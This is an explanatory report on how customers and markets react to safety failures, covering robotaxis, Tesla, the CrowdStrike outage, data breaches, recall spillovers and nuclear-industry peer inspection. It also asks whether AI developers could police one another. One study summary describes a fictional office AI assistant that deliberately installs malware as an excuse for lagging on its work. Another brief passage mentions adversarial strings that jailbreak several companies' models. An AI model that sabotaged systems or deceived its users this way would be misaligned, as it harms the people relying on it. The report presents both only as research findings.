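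None of these failures was as bad as the Cruise crash, so Waymo's growth does not show how riders would react if one of its cars dragged a pedestrian or killed a passenger. The DMV also responded less severely than it did to Cruise, barring Waymo from freeways but not from city streets, where most of its rides take place. Waymo's openness may have contributed to the lighter response, but so may the fault itself, since driving into closed lanes is less serious than dragging a person.

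### Why Tesla kept selling cars

Tesla's driver-assistance software, sold as Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, requires drivers to watch the road and be ready to take over. More deaths have been linked to Tesla's software than to any robotaxi company. In 2024, NHTSA reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. Most American crash reports about driver assistance involve Teslas, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

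Customers kept buying Teslas after the first widely reported Autopilot death, in 2016. Tesla delivered about 76,000 cars that year and 1.81 million in 2023. Juries also sided with the company at first, in two Californian trials in 2023. But in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for a crash that killed a young woman, and ordered it to pay $243 million. Tesla delivered a record number of cars that quarter, though mainly because American buyers were hurrying to use a tax credit before it expired.

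Tesla's deliveries fell to 1.79 million in 2024 and 1.64 million in 2025. Rivals had better and cheaper electric cars by then, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had become a divisive political figure. Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* that Tesla's American sales from October 2022 to April 2025 would have been 67 to 83 percent higher without Musk's political activities. If that is roughly right, many buyers avoided Tesla for a reason they cared about. No comparable fall followed the Autopilot deaths. Some buyers may have stayed away because of them, but too few to stop sales from growing more than twentyfold in seven years.

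Buyers may also have blamed the drivers for crashes, as Tesla did, or believed that they themselves would pay attention. Either belief would make a crash less alarming to a Tesla buyer than to a robotaxi passenger, who has no control over the car. Regulators were more concerned about the name Autopilot. In December 2025, the California DMV threatened to suspend Tesla's sales in the state for 30 days because a judge had found the term misleading. Tesla stopped using it there and kept its licence.

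Tesla began its own robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat to watch the car. It started offering some rides without an employee in January 2026, when its San Francisco-area service still used human drivers. Tesla had reported at least 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin by early 2026, but that count cannot be compared with Waymo's crash rate without reliable mileage figures. IIHS notes that companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

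### Price, waiting time and the missing driver

Waymo competes mainly with human drivers. The data firm YipitData estimated that by November 2024 Waymo had 22 percent of ride-hailing trips within its San Francisco service area, about the same as Lyft, while Uber had 55 percent. Uber and Lyft do not publish ride counts by city, so more recent shares are uncertain. Judging by fleet size, Waymo is strongest in the San Francisco area, where it had over 1,200 cars in September 2026, followed by Los Angeles with 900 and Phoenix with 500, according to Bloomberg figures reproduced by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. It had only about 100 in Dallas and over 50 in Houston.

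Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, according to data from the company Gridwise described in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). Waymo is a plausible cause, but the timing alone does not rule out others, such as weaker demand or more drivers competing for the same trips.

Waymo won its share while charging more than its competitors. Obi, an app that compares fares, found in the spring of 2025 that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. In a second comparison that winter, Tesla charged only about $8, less than half Waymo's price, but it had too few cars to attract many riders, and its customers waited about 15 minutes for a car, almost three times as long as Waymo's.

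Waiting time matters enough to riders that Waymo sells shorter waits. In June 2026, it invited frequent riders to join a $29.99-a-month membership with priority pickups (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). Members also get free cancellations and 10 percent of their fares back as credit, so the fee does not measure how much they would pay for faster pickups alone.

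Safety may be one reason people pay more for Waymo, but passengers also praise the quiet, the smooth driving and the absence of a stranger in the car. Some women have told reporters that they feel safer without a driver, which has nothing to do with crash rates. The American Automobile Association found in early 2025 that 61 percent of American drivers would be afraid to ride in a driverless car and 13 percent would trust one. Waymo's customers probably come disproportionately from the 13 percent, so a crash may affect their views less than the public's.

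In Austin and Atlanta, riders book Waymo through Uber's app, which may send a human driver instead. Growth in Waymo rides there depends partly on how Uber assigns cars, so it is weaker evidence that passengers prefer Waymo.

### Was Waymo safer than its rivals?

Waymo became the largest American robotaxi operator, but there is little evidence that it was safer than Cruise. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes and 89 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a driver would probably have reported to the police, but it could not calculate Cruise's crash rate because it lacked the company's mileage. Cruise said in 2023 that, in their first million driverless miles, its cars had fewer than half as many collisions as human ride-hailing drivers.

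By the time of the October crash, Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles, mostly in San Francisco. Waymo uses a human rate of 0.39 serious crashes per million miles for that city, so human drivers would have had about two in 5 million miles. At Waymo's own rate there, the chance of at least one would have been about one in ten. The crash is some evidence that Cruise was less safe than Waymo, but no evidence that it was more dangerous than a human driver. The car then pulled over with a person under it, which is stronger evidence against Cruise because every Cruise car ran the same software. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to correct the software.

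Even if Waymo was the safest, its success would not prove that safety attracts customers. If safety had no effect, the safest of four companies would still have a one-in-four chance of finishing first. Waymo also started earliest and had an owner willing to fund it for more than 15 years. Investors put another $16 billion into it in February 2026, two months after the school bus recall. Uber and GM gave up on their self-driving businesses, which might have survived with owners as patient as Alphabet.

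Waymo's good safety record may have helped it less directly, by letting it keep its permits while it grew. Cruise lost its DMV permit and then its funding from GM, so San Francisco riders who wanted a driverless car could only choose Waymo. Waymo's lead in that city is therefore due more to those two decisions than to passengers comparing the companies' crashes.

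## Do software customers leave after outages and breaches?

Businesses that buy software can't switch companies as easily as robotaxi riders, who can do so between trips. They often sign contracts for several years and install the software on thousands of computers. Unlike most sellers, software firms can also repair their product after selling it. The harmful failures are mostly outages, when a product stops working, and data breaches, when outsiders get hold of private information. Software firms rarely publish reliable market shares, so this section mostly uses figures on how much customers kept spending.

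### Why insecure software wins markets

In a 2001 paper, *Why Information Security Is Hard*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson blamed insecure software more on market economics than on bad engineering. Software becomes more useful as more people use it, because users can exchange files and other firms write programs for the most popular system. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant supplier, so entering early is a large advantage. Anderson therefore thought it rational for Microsoft to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

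A company that wants to dominate its market also has to attract firms that write programs for its system. Strict security makes their work harder, so the company has a reason to leave security until later. Buyers do little to correct this, because they can't tell whether software is secure and won't pay extra for a promise that it is.

Much of the damage also falls on other people. Anderson, following the economist Hal Varian, thought that people might spend $100 to protect their own computers from viruses, but hardly $1 to stop criminals from using those computers to attack someone else. Anderson's evidence that it matters who is responsible for losses came from banks. American banks had to refund a disputed cash-machine withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong, while British banks could usually leave the customer with the loss. The British banks grew careless and suffered more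 fraud.

### Selling first and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later*, a 2006 paper by Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang, models part of this argument. In the model, a firm chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on patching it afterwards. A firm that waits can remove more bugs before release but loses sales in the meantime. If it releases early, the remaining bugs lower what customers will pay, but the firm can recover some of that loss by spending on patches.

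A patch costs about as much to write for a thousand customers as for a million. Suppose waiting to finish the tests would cost a firm $10 per customer in lost sales. If it releases now, the bugs will make the program worth $15 less to each customer, but a $2 million patch would cut that loss to $3. With 100,000 customers, releasing early and patching costs $2.3 million and waiting costs $1 million, so the firm waits. With a million customers, releasing early and patching costs $5 million and waiting costs $10 million, so the firm releases the buggy version. A carmaker that had to spend $20 repairing each car would wait, however many cars it sold.

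The paper's main result is that the larger the market, the earlier and buggier the release, and the more the firm spends on patching. More surprisingly, a monopolist releases its program later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, partly because it keeps only some of what customers gain from having the program sooner. But this second result leaves out harm to outsiders, which was one of Anderson's main worries, and it depends on patches reaching customers and working.

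### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches a company's computers for intruders. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so a crash in that part crashes the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a routine update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Latka's *CrowdStrike Revenue Grew 29% to $3.95B in Its Outage Year* traces the fault to the update defining 21 inputs when the software on the machines supplied only 20. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not start up to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

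The CrowdStrike outage crashed fewer than 1 percent of the world's Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals, broadcasters and payment networks. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, which insures against such outages, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's direct costs up to January 2025 were $60.1 million after insurance, according to Latka.

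Courts may still make CrowdStrike bear more of the loss. Delta sued for about $500 million, and in May 2025 a judge let most of the case go ahead, although CrowdStrike says its contract caps what it owes at a few million dollars. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* records that airline passengers also sued. They had never bought Falcon, so they could not respond by switching to another vendor.

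In the table below, recurring revenue is the yearly value of CrowdStrike's subscriptions. Gross retention is the share of that revenue CrowdStrike kept from existing customers over the past year, and net retention also counts their extra purchases.

| Quarter ending | New recurring revenue | Total recurring revenue | Growth in a year | Gross retention | Net retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $282 million | $3.44 billion | 34% | – | 119% |
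| April 2024 | $212 million | $3.65 billion | 33% | 97% or more | – |
| July 2024 (outage) | $218 million | $3.86 billion | 32% | 97% or more | – |
| October 2024 | $153 million | $4.02 billion | 27% | 97% | 115% |
| January 2025 | $224 million | $4.24 billion | 23% | 97% | 112% |
| April 2025 | $194 million | $4.44 billion | 22% | 97% | 112% |
| July 2025 | $221 million | $4.66 billion | 20% | 97% | 111% |
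| October 2025 | $265 million | $4.92 billion | 23% | 97% | 114% |
| January 2026 | $331 million | $5.25 billion | 24% | 97% | 115% |
| April 2026 | $256 million | $5.51 billion | 24% | – | – |
| July 2026 | $333 million | $5.84 billion | 25% | – | – |
| October 2026 | $419 million | $6.26 billion | 27% | – | – |

Most of these are CrowdStrike's own figures. The retention rates for the four quarters to January 2026 come from SaaStr, a publication about the software business. The last row comes from secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), which summarizes the company's latest filing. For July 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that both retention rates had risen, without giving numbers.

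### How much business did CrowdStrike lose?

CrowdStrike's total recurring revenue never fell, but its growth slowed. In the two quarters after the outage, the company added $377 million of recurring revenue, compared with $505 million in the same two quarters a year earlier. The difference of $128 million is about 3 percent of its recurring revenue at the time. If the amount added had kept growing at the 16 percent year-over-year rate of the previous two quarters, CrowdStrike would have added about $209 million more than it did, or 5 percent of its recurring revenue.

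Latka concludes that CrowdStrike kept its existing customers but lost additional sales to them. The annual figures support this. Net retention can be used to divide each year's new recurring revenue between existing and new customers. By this calculation, existing customers added about $490 million in the year to January 2024, $410 million in the year of the outage and $640 million in the year after. New customers added between $370 million and $400 million in each of the three years.

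On CrowdStrike's results call in March 2025, an analyst calculated that growth from selling more to existing customers had slowed from 21 percent to 15 percent over the year, while growth from new customers had held steady at 10 to 11 percent (Refinitiv, *CrowdStrike Holdings Inc Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025).

The outage probably did not cause the whole fall in net retention from 119 to 112 percent. Retention had already fallen from about 125 percent the year before, as often happens when a software company grows and its customers have fewer products left to add. The quarterly figures are better evidence that the outage mattered, because new business dropped sharply right after it. CrowdStrike also told investors that customers were taking longer to decide on purchases.

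### Were the customers loyal or stuck?

CrowdStrike's gross retention rate of 97 percent can overstate customer loyalty because it subtracts only customers who have left. A customer that stays but halves its spending still counts in full. Recurring revenue can also overstate loyalty, because CrowdStrike assumes that customers will renew any contract due to expire in the next 12 months and keeps counting an expired contract while the two sides are still negotiating.

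Most of CrowdStrike's contracts run for more than a year, so many customers could not leave straight after the outage. If every contract lasted three years and customers had signed them at an even pace, only a third of revenue would come up for renewal in any year. Gross retention of 97 percent would then mean that CrowdStrike lost 9 percent of the revenue up for renewal. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, CrowdStrike still warned that customers might leave later.

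This explanation has weakened with time. By the end of October 2026, 27 months after the outage, all the one-year and two-year contracts that predated it had come up for renewal, along with roughly three-quarters of the three-year contracts. A delayed wave of departures should have appeared by then, but growth was speeding up.

CrowdStrike also kept customers after the outage by offering them lower prices, additional products, professional services and longer subscriptions. If a customer paying $120,000 for 12 months gets three more months free, the yearly value of its contract falls to $96,000, and net retention falls even though nobody has left. Part of the reputational penalty was therefore lower prices, which a count of lost customers doesn't include. Some of the later recovery may be these offers running out.

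Switching was also difficult. A company that leaves CrowdStrike has to replace software on every computer it owns and risks a break-in if it makes a mistake. By July 2026, 51 percent of CrowdStrike's customers used at least six of its products, so many would have had to replace several at once.

Customers also had sensible reasons to stay. The crash was weak evidence of how well Falcon caught intruders. CrowdStrike also responded by testing updates more thoroughly, releasing them in stages and letting customers decide when to install them, so a buyer could reasonably think another such failure was unlikely.

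New customers are the best test of CrowdStrike's reputation because they had no CrowdStrike software to remove and no contract to wait out. They brought in about as much business after the outage as before. They, too, may have received discounts, and CrowdStrike might have expected more business from them in a growing market. But there is no sign that large numbers of new buyers avoided the company.

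The fast growth of 2026 is weaker evidence that customers forgave CrowdStrike. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, credited the growth largely to companies' need for protection as they adopt AI, which would have raised sales at most security firms. Investors regained confidence much earlier. CrowdStrike's shares lost more than a third of their value in the two weeks after the outage but recovered the loss by the end of that year. In November 2026, the company agreed to buy another security firm, Zscaler, for about $43.9 billion in its own shares, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) reports.

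### What consumers do after a data breach

Shoppers have no long contract and no staff to retrain, so they can react more freely. In 2018, Ramkumar Janakiraman, Joon Ho Lim and Rishika Rishika published a study of a retailer that had announced a data breach. Hackers had reached some of the retailer's sales channels but not others. The researchers used individual purchase records to compare the change in spending among customers whose data the hackers had taken with the change among customers whose data was safe. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as the season.

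The affected customers cut their spending by about a third relative to unaffected customers. Some moved to the retailer's unaffected channels instead of leaving, and those who had bought the most before the breach reacted least. If, for example, the breach affected one in ten customers and they had spent as much as everyone else, the retailer would lose about 3 percent of its sales. The true loss could be larger, because the news may also have put off customers whose data was safe, and comparing the two groups wouldn't show that.

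In *When the Data Are Out* (2024), Dana Turjeman and Fred Feinberg studied a more embarrassing breach, at a matchmaking website for people seeking affairs. All the users heard the news at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. The researchers compared them with people who had joined earlier and had reached the same stage of membership before the breach. In the three weeks or less that they were followed after the announcement, paying male users in the United States became less likely to search the site or send messages, and more likely to delete their photos. The deletions suggest that some wanted to limit the damage without closing their accounts. Three weeks is too short to show how many eventually left, and users of most other products have less to hide, so they may react differently.

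In surveys, far more people say they would leave a company after a data breach than report having left one. In 2017, the security company Gemalto surveyed about 10,000 people in several countries, and 70 percent said they would stop doing business with a company after a breach. RAND researchers surveyed Americans in 2015, and 11 percent of those who had received notice of a breach said they had stopped dealing with the company.

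The gap between the two surveys is probably too large to be explained by differences in the people and breaches they covered. Leaving takes more effort than saying you would leave. It also can't bring the stolen data back, so a customer who believes the company has fixed the problem gains little by leaving.

The mobile operator T-Mobile shows how little a large breach can affect growth. In August 2021, it disclosed that a hacker had stolen personal data on tens of millions of people. It gained about 2.9 million phone customers on monthly bills that year and 3.1 million the next. T-Mobile also agreed to pay $350 million to settle customers' lawsuits, so the breach cost it money through the courts, even though any loss of customers is hard to see in these figures.

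### Zoom's growth during a scandal

During the pandemic, the video-meeting service Zoom grew from about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 to 200 million by March 2020. Journalists and researchers soon found serious problems. Strangers were breaking into meetings to shout abuse or show pornography, and Zoom's iPhone app was sending data to Facebook. The company had also advertised end-to-end encryption that it did not offer, and which would have kept even Zoom from listening in.

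On 1 April 2020, Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, stopped work on new features for 90 days so engineers could focus on security and privacy. Zoom made passwords and waiting rooms the default for many meetings, and introduced real end-to-end encryption that October. Its daily participants passed 300 million in April, during the worst of the publicity. Revenue rose from $623 million in the year to January 2020 to $2.65 billion the following year.

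Zoom seems to fit the model of Arora and colleagues well. Making meetings easy to join let strangers in, but it had also helped Zoom spread, and the company paid for repairs once it had a huge market to share the cost. The pandemic caused most of Zoom's growth, though, so we can't tell from the totals how many people the scandal drove away. Microsoft and Google offered similar products, and some large organizations did leave. Security decided the matter for at least one of them. New York City told its schools to stop using Zoom in early April, then allowed it again in May after the company had made changes for them.

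### Does Microsoft show that security doesn't matter?

In the summer of 2023, Microsoft disclosed that hackers linked to China had read email at 22 organizations, including the American commerce secretary's. They had used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login credentials. A government review board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. By then, Russian hackers had also broken into the email of some of Microsoft's senior executives.

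Microsoft's annual revenue still rose by a third, from $212 billion in the year to June 2023 to $282 billion in the year to June 2025. Customers may have stayed despite caring about security, since a large organization's documents, email, passwords and staff training often all depend on Microsoft, which makes switching inconvenient. The company's cloud and AI businesses were also growing fast enough to hide a modest loss of revenue elsewhere.

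Failures can even increase Microsoft's sales, because it also sells security products. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft offered federal agencies free security upgrades after a major Russian hacking campaign became public in 2020. Once the agencies installed them, switching to a competitor was expensive, and many began paying when the free period ended.

Microsoft has nevertheless changed its behaviour under pressure. After a series of computer worms in 2001, Bill Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features, and Microsoft halted work on Windows for weeks to train its programmers and review code. In 2024, it tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. After the Chinese intrusion, American officials pressed Microsoft to give customers free access to activity records that it had previously sold as an extra, and it did. Those records had helped the State Department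 discover the hackers. The government is a regulator as well as a customer, so it can get improvements from a supplier without leaving.

The web browser is a better test of what Microsoft's users wanted, because they could replace it for free in a few minutes. Internet Explorer had more than 90 percent of the market in early 2004. That summer, after criminals used it to steal passwords, an American government security team listed changing browsers as one way to reduce the risk. Mozilla released Firefox in November and advertised it partly as a safer browser. By late 2010, Internet Explorer's share had fallen to about half the market. Firefox and Google's Chrome were also faster and had features that Internet Explorer lacked or added late, so security was probably only one reason people left.

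## Does one firm's failure help its rivals or hurt them too?

As with withdrawn drugs, customers who leave a firm after a failure may go to its rivals or give up that type of product. If they go to rivals, a firm with a good safety record gains customers whenever a careless competitor fails. If they give up the product, the careful firm can lose business over a failure it had no part in.

Suppose two firms split a market. The careful firm has a 1 percent chance of a visible failure each year, the careless firm has a 3 percent chance, and a failure costs the firm responsible $10 billion in future profit. If all of that profit goes to the other firm, the careful firm gains an average of $300 million a year from its rival's failures and loses $100 million from its own. Now suppose no customers switch and each failure also costs the other firm $4 billion. The careful firm then loses an average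 of $220 million a year, more than half of it because of its rival's failures. It still does better than the careless firm, but by $120 million a year instead of $400 million.

A rival can gain market share even when the failure reduces its own sales. If the failing firm's sales fall from 100 to 60 and the rival's fall from 100 to 80, the rival's share rises from 50 to 57 percent.

### When buyers avoid the whole category

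In 2007, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 212 recalls of toys and other children's products. About half of the toy recalls were for lead, and 95 percent involved toys made in China. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (*Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, 2012) studied how sales of infant and preschool toys changed afterwards. Most of the recalled toys were no longer on sale, and shops removed the rest, so nearly all of any fall in sales was spillover onto toys that had not been recalled.

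Manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25 percent fewer of these toys at Christmas 2007 than two years earlier, according to Freedman and colleagues' 2009 working paper. Manufacturers with recalls lost more sales in the types of toy they had recalled, but not in their other toys. Mattel had 12 recalls, but its Christmas sales fell by 18 percent from 2006, compared with 25 percent for the whole market, after adjusting for sales earlier in the year. Mattel therefore seems to have gained market share in the year of its recalls, perhaps because it sold so many types of toy that parents could avoid the recalled ones and still buy from it.

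The recalls may not have caused the whole fall. Without the adjustment for earlier sales, the market shrank by about 13 percent. There was also no similar group of unaffected toys for comparison. A national survey found that families spent more on toys and games, a broader category. Freedman and colleagues suggest that parents bought fewer toys but chose more expensive ones. Sales of books and video games did not fall that year, so a general drop in spending is a less likely explanation for the fall in toy sales.

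Parents who wanted safer toys had few alternatives. In a poll that October, 45 percent of adults said they would avoid toys from China. But toys the researchers could identify as made elsewhere never exceeded 5 percent of sales, and their share did not rise that Christmas.

### How buyers decide which products are alike

Two of the largest recalls show where parents drew the line. RC2 recalled about 1.7 million Thomas the Tank Engine trains and accessories, and Mattel recalled 967,000 toys, many of them figures of characters such as Dora the Explorer. Freedman and colleagues estimated these changes in Christmas sales between 2006 and 2007, again adjusted for sales earlier in the year:

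| Toys | After RC2's Thomas recalls | After Mattel's Dora recall |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling firm: same character, same type of toy | −58.5% | −53% |
| Recalling firm: other brands, same type of toy | Similar fall | −38% |
| Recalling firm: other brands, other types of toy | Slight rise | −12% |
| Rivals: same character | More than −40% | More than +40% |

Most Thomas toys were trains or parts of train sets, so parents could easily confuse RC2's toys with those of other firms. The other Dora toys included umbrellas and a toy kitchen, which looked nothing like the recalled figures. Parents who still wanted a Dora toy could buy one of those instead. The exact percentages are uncertain because toys go in and out of fashion, but the contrast between the two brands is large.

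Buyers also group products by country. In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Firms and Collective Reputation* that the scandal reduced the value buyers placed on other German makers' cars by an average of $2,057 and those makers' annual sales by 34.6 percent.

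The sales estimate looks too high as a measure of cars that went unsold. BMW and Mercedes-Benz together sold about 5 percent fewer cars in the United States in 2016 than in 2015. If the scandal cut their sales by 34.6 percent, they would otherwise have grown by about 45 percent in a single year. Discounts may have won back some buyers and explain part of the gap. Buyers also had some reason to be suspicious. In 2020, Mercedes-Benz's parent company, Daimler, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it too had cheated on diesel emissions tests.

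Borah and Tellis (2016), in *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, found a similar national pattern in what people wrote online about car recalls. For 48 models from Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler, they predicted each day's complaints about a model from earlier complaints about it and other models. Complaints about one model led to more complaints about the same maker's other models and about rivals' models of the same kind. The effect on rivals was strongest between makers from the same country, and leading brands affected smaller ones more than the reverse.

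Kromer's *Social media amplifies damage of product recalls to firms* (2015) reports that online complaints set off by a rival's recall cost an innocent carmaker an average of $7.3 million in share value over six days. That is trivial for a company worth tens of billions of dollars. The effects on sales were more serious. According to the American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press*, a 1 percent rise in concerns about a rival's model was associated with $3.8 million less in monthly sales.

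Chrysler benefited from Toyota's recalls, with fewer complaints and higher sales, at least for a while. But it was the only American maker in the study, so its advantage may have come from something other than its nationality. General Motors tried to win Toyota's customers after a recall over accelerator pedals, but some of the GM brands it advertised used the same pedal (Fang, Astvansh and colleagues, 2024). Buyers who chose by country of origin could therefore have switched from one car with the suspect part to another.

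### Does the cause look specific to one firm?

A rival whose product resembles the failed one can share the blame, but it is also the easiest to switch to, so similarity alone does not predict whether it loses or gains. Chang and Rim argue in *Systemic Attribution Explanation for Negative Crisis Spillover* that the perceived cause matters more. In two experiments with invented company crises, harm spread to other firms when people thought the cause was common in the industry. It spread more if other firms had experienced similar crises, and less if the failing firm had a history of them. A firm that has failed before may therefore hurt its rivals less than a respected firm that fails for the first time.

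This explanation fits the toy recalls, since most manufacturers used factories in China and parents could not check the paint. It also fits the evidence on drugs. Baycol was clearly more dangerous than similar medicines, and rivals gained patients after its withdrawal. Shoppers may also treat a food recall as one firm's problem. *Measuring the short-term spillover impact of a product recall on a brand ecosystem* (2015) found that a 2003 recall of Land O'Lakes butter briefly hurt the company's related products and store brands, but not competing brands.

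Investigators can therefore change how a failure affects rivals by finding its cause. If they trace the failure to one firm's mistake, customers have a reason to switch to its rivals. Until then, a careful firm has trouble proving that its product does not have the same fault, and the failing firm may prefer to describe the problem as industry-wide.

### Do people blame all AI for one failure?

Experiments suggest that people see AI systems as much alike. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, mostly about government services, with 3,724 participants. In one, some participants read an article based on a real case in Arkansas, where an algorithm had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Others read the same article with a person making the decision. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm or person doing the same job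 in Kentucky was to make mistakes. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Most of the other experiments found gaps of half a point to one point.

Participants thought algorithms were more like one another than people are, and this explained much of the gap. When the researchers told them that states used different contractors and that the states' algorithms had little in common, the ratings were 4.64 for algorithms and 4.45 for people, too close to tell apart. The gap also disappeared when a person would check the second algorithm's work and make the final decision. Knowing more about AI made no difference.

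In another of the studies, which compared algorithms with brands, people expected another algorithm to fail more than they expected another brand to (5.14 against 4.21). Longoni and colleagues also cite Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, who found that people judged a brand less harshly when an algorithm rather than a person had caused the harm. If both results hold for AI products, the firm responsible for a failure will lose less than it would for a human mistake, while its careful rivals will lose more.

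Every group in the main experiments read about a failure, so the comparison with people does not show how far the story changed anyone's opinion. Some participants may have expected algorithms to make more mistakes from the start. The result with different contractors is evidence against this, since a general distrust of algorithms should have remained even when participants knew the contractors were different.

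Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied deliberate wrongdoing in *The AI Double Standard*. Participants read about an office assistant that downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the first experiment, with 720 people, this made participants think worse of similar assistants whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human, and the two effects did not differ significantly. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and participants judged all AIs or all humans. The AI's wrongdoing lowered opinions of AIs in general, but the human's did not lower opinions of humans in general. Humans in general are a demanding comparison, because people have met many other humans and know how much they vary.

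De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, warns companies that after an accident people tend to blame the AI first and trust other AI systems less. According to the article, people also blame companies more if they exaggerated what their AI could do, and judge AI more harshly if its maker presented it as humanlike. One of the article's examples is the Cruise crash, but Waymo's driverless taxis gained riders after Cruise left the market.

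These experiments relied mostly on short invented or adapted stories (vignettes), so they cannot show how many customers an AI firm would lose. Participants did not spend money, compare prices or give up a product they used every day. They answered within minutes of reading the story, before the effect had time to fade. In the studies of public services, people said they would be less likely to apply for benefits after an algorithm's failure than after a person's. What people say they will do may not predict what they do, though, since parents also said they would avoid Chinese toys and then kept buying them.

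The vignettes also did not ask people to choose between AI companies. Someone may trust all AI a little less after a failure and still switch from the firm that failed to one that did not. Business customers who test competing models should be less likely to treat them all as the same.

Buyers could reasonably generalize to some extent from one developer's failure to its rivals, because developers use similar methods and their models can share weaknesses. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found that strings of text designed to make freely available models give harmful answers also worked on several companies' commercial models, though rarely on Anthropic's Claude. A buyer who saw one model fail this way had reason to worry about the others, but not equally.

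### How nuclear operators policed one another

When failures hurt rivals, each firm has a reason to make the others safer. In the earlier example, where a failure by the careless firm cost the careful one $4 billion, reducing the careless firm's yearly risk of failure by one percentage point would be worth $40 million a year to the careful firm. If customers switched to the careful firm instead, it would profit from its rival's failures and have no commercial reason to help.

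After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, another accident anywhere in the country might have led the government to close every American nuclear plant. By law, operators also had to contribute if the damages from an accident at another company's reactor exceeded its insurance. Later that year, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe how the industry changed.

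INPO sends teams that include staff from other companies to watch how a plant operates. It also circulates reports of near misses so that operators can correct faults already found at other plants. The inspectors give their criticism to the chief executive in person, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* describes a closed annual meeting where INPO shows the chief executives a ranking of their companies from best to worst.

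Companies faced other pressures besides embarrassment. A plant's score affects what it pays the industry's shared insurer, and in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems. Involving the chief executives probably helped too, since they could pay for repairs. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling likewise concluded that safety in a dangerous industry depends on commitment from the chief executive and the board.

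But INPO also relied on a regulator with greater powers. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the plant's owner a scathing assessment, and the company's chairman and president both left in 1988.

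American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90 percent in most years since 2000, partly because unplanned shutdowns became much rarer. The improvement was not all due to INPO, since the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators earned more when their plants ran reliably.

The Project on Government Oversight said in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that all 110 American reactors were still running with known safety problems that the operators had not fixed or the NRC had not checked. Its count included 389 high-priority improvements that operators said they had made but the NRC had yet to verify. Those improvements may have been sound, but outsiders could not use INPO's inspections to find out, because INPO keeps its plant ratings confidential.

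### Could AI developers do the same?

AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' worries. The experiments suggest that one company's failure could damage trust in the others, and a disaster could bring strict rules for all of them. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so their chief executives could meet in one room, as the nuclear executives do.

The largest difference between nuclear utilities and AI developers is competition. When utilities founded INPO, most had a local monopoly on electricity, so an operator could explain its mistakes to the others without losing customers to them. AI developers compete for the same customers, many of whom already use several companies' models. Describing how a model failed may also reveal how its developer trained it. And a developer that expects to win customers when a rival fails has less reason to help prevent that failure.

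AI developers also lack most of the pressures that supported INPO. No American agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. Developers have no common insurer that charges more after a bad inspection, and no law makes them share the damages from a competitor's accident. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, but an AI body could not easily include every developer whose failures might harm the rest, especially foreign companies and those that let anyone download and alter their models. Inspectors would find it harder to agree on a ranking because developers replace their models so often.

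Developers have tried parts of the nuclear approach. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to collaborate on safety, and its members share some information about threats and weaknesses. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested some of each other's models and published the results. These tests were closer to INPO's inspections, but neither company could make the other fix a problem or delay a release.

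## Does publicity make the punishment fit the harm?

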